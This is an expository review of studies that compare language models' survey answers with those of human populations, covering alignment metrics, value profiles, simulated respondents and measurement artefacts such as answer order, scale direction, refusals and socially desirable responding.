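Most of the early work used Western surveys, and researchers later looked for data from elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Pew surveys on religion in 12 Asian countries and territories. They used Pew's weights and had people translate the questions into local languages. They reported OpinionQA's alignment score along with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which don't account for the order of the options.

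The models had lower alignment scores on religious questions than on other questions. GPT-4o-mini scored about 90.2% on religious questions and 95.2% on the others, while Gemini scored about 89.9% and 94.6%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently misrepresent religious views, especially those of minorities.

Their other measures don't support this as clearly. GPT-4o-mini's Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 0.004 lower for religious questions than for the rest, and Gemini's was 0.018 lower, which would mean a slightly better match on religion. The number of answer options might explain the conflict. Moving 10% of the probability by one step lowers the alignment score by 0.10 on a yes/no question and by 0.03 on a question with four options. If the religious questions have fewer options, they will score worse for the same error. The researchers' evidence of bias against particular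 religious groups comes mainly from separate tests of stereotypes, to which this objection doesn't apply.

The study reports an alignment of 0.95 for Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, which is nearly perfect, and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.88 in English, which is close to the maximum. On ordinary scales, the same answers can't produce both figures. A divergence of 0.88 requires at least 88% of the probability to move to a different option, and each move covers at least one step, so the alignment on a five-point scale could be at most 0.78. The two figures probably describe different questions, with the high alignment coming from non-religious ones. Two measures can rank models differently, as the worked example shows, but there are limits to how much they can disagree, which are useful for checking published results.

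### Europeans by income, religion and country

Wightman and colleagues tested ten recent models to see which Europeans they agree with, using the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. They compared respondents by country and by 15 other characteristics, such as education, income, occupation and religion. They weighted respondents to make each national sample representative, but did not weight countries by population, so that the largest countries would not dominate the results.

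Their score compares a model with one person at a time. If a_p(q) is the person's answer, a_m(q) the model's most frequent answer in 20 attempts, and R_q the number of options, then

Alignment = (1/Q) Σ_q [1 − |a_p(q) − a_m(q)| / R_q]

Averaged over a group, this is the Wasserstein distance between the group and a model that always gives its favourite answer, except that it divides by R instead of R − 1. It therefore favours groups whose members agree. For the divided public in the worked example, no single answer could score above 0.64.

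The score also favours models that stay in the middle of the scale, since a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Overall alignment ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, and the three highest scores belonged to Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues note that Mistral Large and Claude Opus tended to pick middle answers, so caution may partly explain their lead. The researchers attach little meaning to the overall scores and rely on the differences between groups, which changed little when they resampled the models' answers.

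People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs agreed with the models more. So did people who were less religious or more interested in politics. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, and people living comfortably on their household income scored about 0.04 higher than those finding it very difficult. Men and women differed by only 0.01. The largest gap was between countries, with Sweden 0.09 above Bulgaria.

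The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted every country to have the same mix of education, income, religion and the other characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. This suggests that Sweden doesn't score higher just because it has more graduates and fewer religious people. The researchers also tested a hypothetical model that always answers at the midpoint, to see how much of the pattern came from some groups giving more extreme answers than others. It did not reproduce the main differences, though extreme answers might account for some of the smaller ones.

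How well a person's country predicted their agreement with a model depended on the type of question. Across the full set, which includes opinions on climate change, gender equality and the European Union, country predicted agreement at least as well as the 15 other characteristics together. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country predicted agreement on the 21 portraits of the PVQ much less well than those characteristics did. So for these models, much of the apparent alignment with a national culture is agreement with national opinion on current issues. Studies that place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map may have the same problem, because the map is also based on attitude questions.

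### Distances between value profiles

The largest attempt to combine distances with value scores is the study of 106 models by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who concluded that models have values of their own, outside the human range. Their procedure starts like OpinionQA, with a model's probabilities for the answers to 242 questions from the World Values Survey. It then converts these answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values:

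v = Σ_q w_q · Σ_a P(a | q) · φ(a)

Here P(a | q) is the probability of answer a to question q, φ(a) is the numerical score for that answer, and w_q has an entry for each value, which is +1 if the question supports that value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is unrelated. Repeating the calculation for 625 background situations, which combine different levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, produces a cloud of points in ten dimensions for each model. The respondents from each country form another cloud.

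To compare two clouds, Zhang and colleagues treat each as a bell-shaped distribution with an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its spread. The squared distance, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, then has two parts:

W₂² = ‖μ_m − μ_h‖² + Tr(Σ_m + Σ_h − 2(Σ_m^½ Σ_h Σ_m^½)^½)

The first part is the squared distance between the averages, and the second measures the difference in spread. Most models were further from their nearest country than 0.484, the largest distance between any two countries. About 91.9% of the squared gap came from the averages, so in this analysis the models differed from people mainly in their average answers, although many also varied less than people do.

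How unusual a model's position is depends on the human baseline. The study also measures each model's straight-line distance from the average of all respondents and compares it with the average human-to-human distance, 0.527. By this standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro is very far from the average, at 1.505, while Claude Opus 4.6 is at 0.608, Doubao 1.5 at 0.536 and the small Hunyuan 7B at 0.410. National averages are close together because differences between individuals cancel out. A model can therefore lie outside the range of countries and still be no more unusual than many individual people.

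A more serious doubt is whether the questions were matched to the right values, because nearly all of the gap lies in the averages, which depend directly on that matching. The World Values Survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which values each question expresses and used the majority answer. All five assigned the question about how important friends are in a person's life to stimulation and conformity. Schwartz would surely have chosen benevolence (concern for people close to oneself). The researchers treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models with similar training can make the same mistake.

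The human results also suggest a problem. Averaged over all respondents, the three highest values were universalism, power and conformity, although people usually rank power near the bottom on Schwartz's own questionnaires. This is probably because an average score from attitude questions depends on how easy the statements are to agree with as well as how much people care about the value. The models' profiles are similarly odd. Stimulation came first for nine of the twelve models the study classes as closed-source, whereas in Value Portrait most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction.

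The scoring may have a further problem. The formula for models subtracts answers to questions that oppose a value, while the formula for humans is a plain average. If ten questions measure each value, two of them oppose it, and every human and model gives answers worth 0.5, the humans score 0.5 and the models score 0.3. A gap of 0.2 on each of ten values makes a distance of 0.63, which is larger than the distance between any two countries, even though everyone gave the same answers. The problem disappears if the researchers reversed the opposing questions for humans earlier, when they turned answers into numbers. They may have done so, but the published description is unclear on this point.

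These doubts mainly concern the models' positions, not how steady their answers are. A cleaner comparison would skip the mapping. Researchers could give models the 21 portraits from the European Social Survey, centre both sets of ratings, and measure each model's distance from individual respondents as well as from national averages.

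## Whether matching answers means matching people

In a survey, 50% for "strongly agree" means that half the people sampled gave that answer, but the 50% a model assigns to the same answer is not a share of people. The distance measures treat the two percentages as the same kind of quantity, so the meaning of a small distance depends on what the model's percentage represents.

### Three readings of a model's percentages

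The model might be a single respondent who is unsure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they treat a model's steady answers as evidence that it has values of its own. People can be unsure too. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman argued in 1992 that people answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment (recounted in Suchecki and Florès 2026, *Answering the persona, not the person*). The same person could therefore answer differently next week.

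Libovický instead treats each sampled conversation as a respondent. He draws on Andreas's argument that a language model is an ensemble of many agents, and on Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of language models to libraries. A conversation would be like an interview with one of the agents, or one set of ideas taken from the library.

Other researchers treat the model as a whole population. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling", the use of models in place of survey respondents. They suggested thinking of a model as a "complex reflection of the many various patterns of association" among people's ideas and attitudes (quoted in Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*). OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA rely on a similar assumption when they compare a model's token probabilities with the shares of the public that chose each answer.

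Suppose that half of the public strongly agrees that the government should reduce income differences, and the other half strongly disagrees. If a model gives each of these answers a probability of 50%, the distance between its answer distribution and the public's is zero. If we treat the model as one unsure respondent, it resembles nobody, because everyone in this public is certain. If we treat each conversation as a separate respondent, or the model as a population, the match is perfect.

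Suppose the public splits evenly over whether income differences should be smaller and over whether taxes on the rich should be higher, and everyone who wants smaller income differences also wants higher taxes. A model that answers each question at random still has a distance of zero on both.

| Answers | People | Model answering at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with both | 50% | 25% |
| Agree only on income differences | 0% | 25% |
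| Agree only on taxes | 0% | 25% |
| Disagree with both | 50% | 25% |

Half of the model's respondents now hold a combination of views that no person holds. Comparing answers one question at a time can't reveal this. If shares p and q of respondents agree with the two statements, the share that agrees with both can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q), or from 0 to 50% here.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, found this problem in real data. Based on the shares of Americans with credit-card debt and with a car loan in a 2019 Pew survey, anywhere from 0 to 40.6% could have had both. The true figure was 28.0%. The researchers got an estimate of 16.1% when they filled in one answer after another using predictions from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer.

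Another test was whether Jev's probabilities could describe any single population. In a real population, the number of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan is the same whichever is counted first. With Jev, reversing the order moved 8.8% of the probability to different combinations of answers, and 11.9% in a set of questions about race. Whatever the true population is, at least one of the two orders must be wrong by at least half the difference between them. Jev's probabilities therefore did not describe a single population in either set of questions, though the test covered only those two sets and one model.

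### Answers that belong to one person

Libovický tested whether a model's answers within one conversation resemble those of a human respondent. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B in English, German and Czech. He then compared their answers with those of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China. To reduce refusals, he dropped questions about income, health and personal experience and made others less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". Each run covered the whole questionnaire in one conversation. The models gave either a number alone or a justification followed by a number, under greedy decoding or sampling.

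In English, sampling brought all four models closer to the American averages than greedy decoding did, with or without reasoning. With sampling, reasoning brought three models closer to Americans but roughly doubled EuroLLM's error. A stable comparison took about 100 runs for averages and several hundred for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whereas earlier studies typically used one to ten.

To find out whether the answers within a conversation belong together, Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across runs for the model. If r_h(i, j) and r_m(i, j) are these correlations for questions i and j, the self-correlation distance is

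D = √( Σ_i Σ_j (r_m(i, j) − r_h(i, j))² )

Applying the same formula to one set of correlations alone, without subtracting the other, gives its norm, which measures how strongly the answers hang together overall. (The published figures are too small to be the plain sums for 143 questions, so they must be on a reduced scale and are only useful for comparison with one another.) These are the results for sampled answers in English, compared with Americans, whose own norm is 1.66:

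| Model | Squared difference of averages | Norm | Self-correlation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, reasoning | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
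| Qwen 2.5, reasoning | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

Mistral with reasoning came closest to Americans question by question, with a difference of 0.022, about the same as that between Britons and Czechs. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, well above the distances between countries, which ranged from 0.64 (Germany and China) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran).

The norms help to explain this. Mistral's was 2.80 and the American one was 1.66, so the distance between their correlations had to be at least 2.80 − 1.66 = 1.14, even if both followed the same pattern. Mistral's simulated respondents were too consistent, especially on social and political questions, where one answer predicted the others far better than it does among Americans. Llama 3 with reasoning had correlations of about the right overall strength, so its distance of 1.29 must come mainly from correlations between the wrong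 questions.

Some of Mistral's consistency may come from how the questions were asked. Each answer stayed in the conversation, so a model that tends to follow high ratings with high ones and low ratings with low ones would give strongly correlated answers to neighbouring questions.

Libovický concludes that the models are consistently further from human populations than those populations are from one another. That holds for the comparison with Americans but not for every country: Llama 3, giving only numbers in English, was 0.93 from Chinese respondents, slightly less than the distance between Americans and Iranians. He also reports that set-ups that match average answers better tend to match correlations worse. In the detailed results, Llama 3 and Mistral follow this pattern, but EuroLLM and Qwen weakly follow the opposite one. A closer match on averages can therefore come with either a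 better or a worse match on correlations.

Correlations also matter for value scores, because a value score averages items meant to rise and fall together. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on Europeans' answers to the PVQ portraits. When they trained it on one question at a time, it predicted the answer distributions in new countries well, but Cronbach's alpha differed from the human figure by 0.49 on average. They then added a second model, trained on complete questionnaires, and reweighted its simulated respondents to match the predicted distributions. The error in alpha fell to 0.03, with no loss of accuracy on single questions. Language models therefore need not produce incoherent respondents, although this method requires thousands of real questionnaires, or at least a thousand in a smaller version of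 the experiment.

### The nearest simulated respondent

Correlations summarise a whole sample, so they don't show whether it contains anyone like a particular person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, look for each person's closest match. They treat a respondent as a list of 100 answers and measure the distance between two respondents as their average difference per question. For every person, they find the nearest simulated respondent. The respondent coverage gap is

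RCG = d₉₅(people → simulated respondents) / d₉₅(people → other people)

Here d₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the nearest distances, so the measure is sensitive to the people the simulation covers worst. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers people as well as a second human sample of the same size would. When the researchers used a real second sample as a check, they got 1.00.

They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, on the American sample of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies. A model simulated 100 respondents for each of more than 1,300 groups, defined by up to eight traits such as sex and age. Every question came with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers.

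The researchers compared the language models with three statistical methods that don't use one. The first draws each answer independently, based on the share of people who chose each option, as the random model did in the example about taxes. The second divides people into two types with different answer shares. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between answers to pairs of questions.

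| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models covered people worse than the method that treats answers as independent. The comparison favors the statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the same people who were to be covered, while the models received only a few traits. After the researchers corrected the models' answer shares for each question, the models did slightly better than the independent method. The models therefore capture some of the information about which answers go together, but less than a table of pairwise correlations does.

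Even a gap slightly above 1 can mean that the answers are seriously incoherent. On the World Values Survey, choosing each answer independently raises the gap only to 1.16, although the resulting answers don't make sense as the views of one person.

Llama 3.3 70B produced typical people, who were unusually close to some real respondents but left others without a match. On the election questions, GPT-5.4 nano also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Larger models and more reasoning mostly narrowed the gap, but they shifted the answers towards typical people, and no model did as well as the copula at any setting. Simulating more people narrowed the gap slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open-weight models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent answers reached 1.00.

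*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) audited 37 models using 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work and organisational change. It combined six properties of the answers, including correlations and reliability, into one score. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula scored 0.82, without an unfair advantage, because it was fitted only to other employees' answers. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. A simple classifier could tell the models' samples from the human sample almost perfectly.

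### How much variation models lose

Simulated samples usually vary less than human ones, but estimates of how much less differ widely. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 fourteen facts about each of 2,012 Singaporeans, such as age, religion and occupation, and had it answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics as that person 30 times. On average, the standard deviation of its answers was 24% of the human one. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviations for three open-weight models were 67% to 85% of the human ones on a Taiwanese election survey.

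In the Taiwan study, Ku and colleagues gave the models much more information, including 28 of each person's answers to other political questions and the share of the population that chose each answer to the questions they had to predict. The results of ordinary statistical predictors in the same study show how much this information matters.

| Predictor | Information about each person | Ratio of standard deviations |
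| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, Singapore | 14 background facts | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression, Taiwan | 5 background facts | 0.38 |
| Random forest, Taiwan | 5 background facts, 28 answers | 0.72 |
| Language models, Taiwan | 5 background facts, 28 answers | 0.67–0.85 |

The questions differed too. On eight of the Singapore questions, including those about theft, bribery and terrorism, GPT-5.4's answers had a standard deviation of zero. Leaving these out raises the average ratio to about 34%. On homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans, the ratio was 70%. The Taiwanese questions dealt mostly with parties, politicians and trust in government, on which people openly disagree. We can't tell how much each difference contributes without giving the same model both sets of questions and both amounts of information.

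Best guesses vary less than people's actual answers. If a profile explains a share R² of the variance in people's answers, a predictor that gives everyone the average answer for their profile will have a standard deviation √R² times the human one. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, 31 facts about a person, including their ratings of all 21 PVQ portraits in the European Social Survey, explained 19% of the variance in answers to 15 other questions. Even a perfect predictor of these averages would have a standard deviation only about 0.44 times the human one. Predicting individuals' answers well can therefore conflict with reproducing the variation among them. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that these prompt changes can make the answer distributions fit worse.

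However, a model's answers can vary more without being more realistic. Suchecki and Florès had two models answer in the roles of 14,000 Europeans. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash had 87% of the human variance and those of GPT-5-mini had 62%, much more than a best guess would produce. But most of this variation came from exaggerated differences between profiles. These differences accounted for 62 of Gemini's 87 percentage points and 47 of GPT-5-mini's 62, compared with 19 of 100 among the people themselves. The answers of real people with the same profile varied far more than the models' answers for that profile.

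The question about reducing income differences shows how this happens. In people's answers, the equality portrait accounted for 14% of what the profiles could predict, and country of residence for 36%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the equality portrait accounted for 67%. The simulated people's opinions follow almost directly from the value that sounds most relevant, whereas real people's opinions also depend on national politics and much else.

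The same experiment tests Libovický's idea that each conversation can count as a respondent. If conversations can, repeated runs with one profile should differ about as much as different people who share that profile. The researchers ran 1,000 profiles through GPT-5-mini three times. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. Some of the human variation is measurement error, but the gap is large enough that repeated runs look more like one person answering again than like several people.

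Simulated answers can have a reasonable overall spread and still miss a whole group of people. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had gpt-oss-120b rate the digital skills of 1,300 simulated Koreans. The spread of skill was 62% of that among real people for computers and 73% for mobile devices. Among real people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% said they could not do any of the computer tasks, but none of the simulated people in that group said so.

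### Whether a model should mirror a population

For a researcher who wants to replace survey respondents with a model, all of these differences are errors. But it isn't obvious that a chatbot people consult for advice should follow public opinion in its answers.

On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), survey respondents in Singapore gave a man beating his wife an average of 1.30, so at least a few chose a number above 1. GPT-5.4 chose 1 practically every time. This makes it a poor simulation of Singaporeans, but few people would want a chatbot to tell some users that beating one's wife is sometimes justifiable because a few survey respondents said so. Some of those respondents may also have misread the scale, in which case a perfect match would reproduce their mistakes.

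The case for mirroring is stronger on questions where people have legitimate reasons to disagree. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, both models' answers were about half a human standard deviation more favourable to income redistribution than those of the Europeans they were simulating, and less supportive of teaching children obedience. If a chatbot leaned the same way in its own advice, it would favour one side of an open political argument in every conversation about it. People on the other side could reasonably object, and comparing the chatbot's answers with those of a human sample is a good way to find such a lean.

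Finding that a model leans one way doesn't settle how it should answer instead. A chatbot with users in many countries can't match all of their populations at once, and public opinion changes. Matching the public's distribution of answers also doesn't treat individual users fairly. If half the public strongly supported redistribution and half strongly opposed it, a chatbot could match that split exactly by voicing strong support to a random half of its users and strong opposition to the rest, but each user would hear only one side. A reply that explains both positions and how many people hold them would be more useful to everyone.

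The distance measures can penalise such even-handedness. A model that always picks the neutral midpoint, like model A in the earlier example, has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 1 from a public split equally between the two extremes. A model that always strongly agrees has a distance of 0.56, because half of the public shares its answer. The Wasserstein distance is the same for both models.

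## How wording and answer format change the result

The comparisons so far have taken a model's survey answers at face value. But answers also depend on details that have nothing to do with their meaning, such as whether "very important" is option A or option D. An artefact is a result that comes from the way researchers measure something and not from the thing itself. These are the main ones in surveys of language models:

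| Artefact | Example | In people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label preference | A model picks A more often than B, whichever answers the letters stand for | No clear equivalent |
| Position preference | A model favours the last option on the list | Yes |
| Scale direction | A model answers 2 whether 1 means "very important" or "not at all important" | Partly, since reversing a scale also changes which option comes first |
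| No neutral option | A model that would have answered "no preference" has to take a side | Yes |
| Refusal | A model won't rate whether abortion is justifiable | Yes, people also skip questions or say "don't know" |
| Socially desirable answering | A model gives itself a kinder personality when the questions look like a test | Yes |

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) summarise the evidence from human surveys in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. People who read a questionnaire tend to favour early options, and people who listen to an interviewer tend to favour late ones. Many also tend to choose the middle of a scale if it has one, especially when there is no "don't know" option. Psychologists have been concerned about social desirability since the 1950s, when Edwards described people's tendency to accept flattering statements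 about themselves and reject unflattering ones (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024).

### The letter A

The early warning about models came from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about matters such as sex, health insurance and employment. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they used the token probabilities of the answer letters. They then repeated each question with the answers in different orders, so that every answer took its turn as A. If a question has k options, and P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders, then

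A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

A-bias is zero for a model that responds only to content, and 0.5 for one that always answers A on a yes/no question. All 43 models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. A was always the first option here, so the measure doesn't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. But the bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, whereas people favor a position.

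Averaging a model's answers over every order of the answer options removes the effect of the letters. A model that always answers A would average 50/50 on a yes/no question, because each answer is labeled A half the time. The base models' averages were close to an even split on every question. Americans' answers vary much more between questions. They split almost evenly between male and female, but most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Instruction-tuned models varied more than base models but were not reliably closer to Americans. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census than to random answering on only 6 of the 25 questions.

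A model has no sex or health insurance, so answering these questions at random is not much of a failure. The finding matters because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same pattern in opinion surveys, including the Pew questions in OpinionQA. Models whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options best match groups that are evenly divided, as with OLMo 3.1 and Mongolia. On the Pew questions, people over 65 are the least evenly divided age group, and widowed people are the least evenly divided marital group. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models matched both groups poorly. That mismatch may therefore reflect how much the people in these groups agree with each other more than whose opinions the models learnt.

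### Order effects in newer models

Rupprecht and colleagues asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each question 25 times for each version of the wording. When they reversed the order of the options, every model chose the originally first option more often in its new position at the end. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%. The largest increase, for Llama 3.1 8B, is partly due to a low starting rate. The model gave only 1,550 answers to each version, so it can have chosen the first option at most about 5% of the time before the reversal. The results may also combine the effects of position and numbering, since each option keeps its number in the paper's example, but the numbers stay in place in its description of the method.

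Some models were much more consistent than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers in both orders on 69% of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50%, and Llama 3.2 1B on none. Larger models were more consistent overall, but Mistral 7B, a small model, reached 68%.

More recent work has mostly found small order effects, with exceptions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled five options at random, and Claude chose the one in position A in 22.1% of 29,580 answers about escalation, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly minor order and label effects, except in GPT-5 mini. That model's answers shifted by up to 15.8 percentage points towards the first option when it restated its view in its own words, and by up to 23.3 points towards the last option when it answered yes or no. Because these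 shifts went in opposite directions, a correction based on one format would have increased the bias in the other.

A small average effect can also hide many changes on single questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the answer "unknown" in a test of social bias. Wherever it appeared, the model chose it on between 92.6% and 95.4% of the questions, but on 7.8% of the questions, changing the position alone switched the model between answering and abstaining. The average is therefore good enough to compare models on a whole test, but not to support a claim about a model's view of one issue.

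### Reversing the scale

If a model always answers 2 on a four-point scale, its answer means "rather important" when 1 is "very important", and "not very important" when 1 is "not at all important". Reversing the labels therefore changes the model's measured score by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. People in 15 countries had answered the same questions. In one comparison the researchers reversed the scale. In another they compared replies given as a number with replies given as the text of the option. Both changes shifted the models' answers, often by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

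An average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. If country averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries picked at random will differ by slightly more than this, about 0.13 on average, and some pairs will differ by much more. But a study that uses only one format can't tell whether a gap of about 0.114 comes from culture or from the layout of the question.

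Other studies disagree about how much the direction of the scale matters. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved average answers by about 0.20, and suggested that the small size of its base model, Phi-3 Mini, might be one reason. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the scales of OpinionQA questions and found that whether the highest number meant agreement or disagreement generally made no significant difference. The number of points mattered more, with two-point scales matching human answers much worse than scales with four or more.

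The request for an explanation can matter more than either. Khan and colleagues also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as a long-term or a short-term outlook. Changing the scale from four points to five or six had an effect of at most 0.09, on ratings that ran from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of up to 0.77. (The formulas for the two effects differ slightly, but not enough to explain such a gap.)

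### Lives in different countries

The lack of a neutral option affected one of the best-known claims about model values. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or some number in another, without a neutral option. They reported that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

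Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of the 11 countries in both directions, once on a four-point scale with no midpoint and once on a five-point scale with one. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as it had in the original study by Mazeika and colleagues. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely creates such preferences rather than revealing stable ones. Their study is not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings, whereas the original study calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another.

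The neutral answer is also the safest, so it doesn't prove that the model would treat the countries equally. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "prefer not to answer" option to tests of social bias. One 70-billion-parameter model chose it between 1.4% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the test. When models did answer, their preferences closely resembled those they showed when forced to choose. GPT-4o always gave the neutral answer in the five-point version of the lives experiment, so that version provides no evidence about which countries it would favor if it had to choose.

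A forced choice shows which option a model favors when it has to pick one, which matters for software that ranks patients or applicants. A neutral option shows how readily the model treats the options as equal. A forced choice is not enough to support the claim that "GPT-4o values Pakistani lives more than American ones", because a very slight preference and a strong one can both produce the same choice every time.

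Neutral answers are common in other comparisons too. *How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the models did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. But models can also choose a midpoint for reasons other than indifference. When Rupprecht and colleagues turned four-point scales into five-point ones, the answers of all nine models moved towards the centre. On 11-point scales, every model except the smallest chose the middle more often than any other option.

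### Refusals and flattering answers

Models tend to refuse the questions people disagree about most. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 7B failed to give a usable answer to 91.3% of the questions about elections. Wightman and colleagues, who compared models with Europeans, found that different models refused similar questions. The researchers excluded any question that at least one model refused in all 20 attempts. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it removes contentious questions that would have helped distinguish the models.

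A model can also give the answer that sounds best. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) gave personality questionnaires to models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Their scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait when the prompt said that the questions came from a personality survey, even if it contained only one question. The scores also changed when a prompt contained ten questions instead of one, which makes it easier to infer that this is a test. There is some evidence that value questionnaires have the same problem. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models avoid reporting less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but express them in answers to indirect prompts. If value questionnaires are affected, the profiles that Rozen and colleagues obtained by presenting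 57 portraits at once are not directly comparable with profiles from portraits presented one at a time.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, put a number on the problem. Nine models played 50 invented people with known personalities and filled in the same questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. If Δ is the change in a person's score between the two, counted as positive when it goes in the desirable direction, the effect is

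d = average of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

The effect was consistently large with ordinary ratings. The researchers then arranged the statements in 30 pairs and asked the model which statement in each pair was more accurate. The paired statements described different traits but were about equally desirable, so neither was the obviously nicer choice. This substantially reduced the effect, and the answers still mostly recovered the intended personalities, though the loss of accuracy varied from model to model.

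This method misses models that give flattering answers in both conditions, because their Δ is near zero, as an honest model's would be. Okada and colleagues could check for this because they knew the personality each model was meant to play, but nobody knows a model's own values in advance. Another limitation is that language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which statements were equally desirable, although the researchers compared these ratings with human norms.

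### Models on the cultural map

All of these artefacts can affect the placing of models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The best-known attempt is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten survey questions on which the map is based, covering subjects such as religion, abortion, trust and respect for authority. The prompt told the model to answer as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten versions of this phrase, such as "typical person" and "world citizen". They then converted the answers into map coordinates and measured the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories:

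d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

When told to answer as an average human being, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When GPT-4o was told to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

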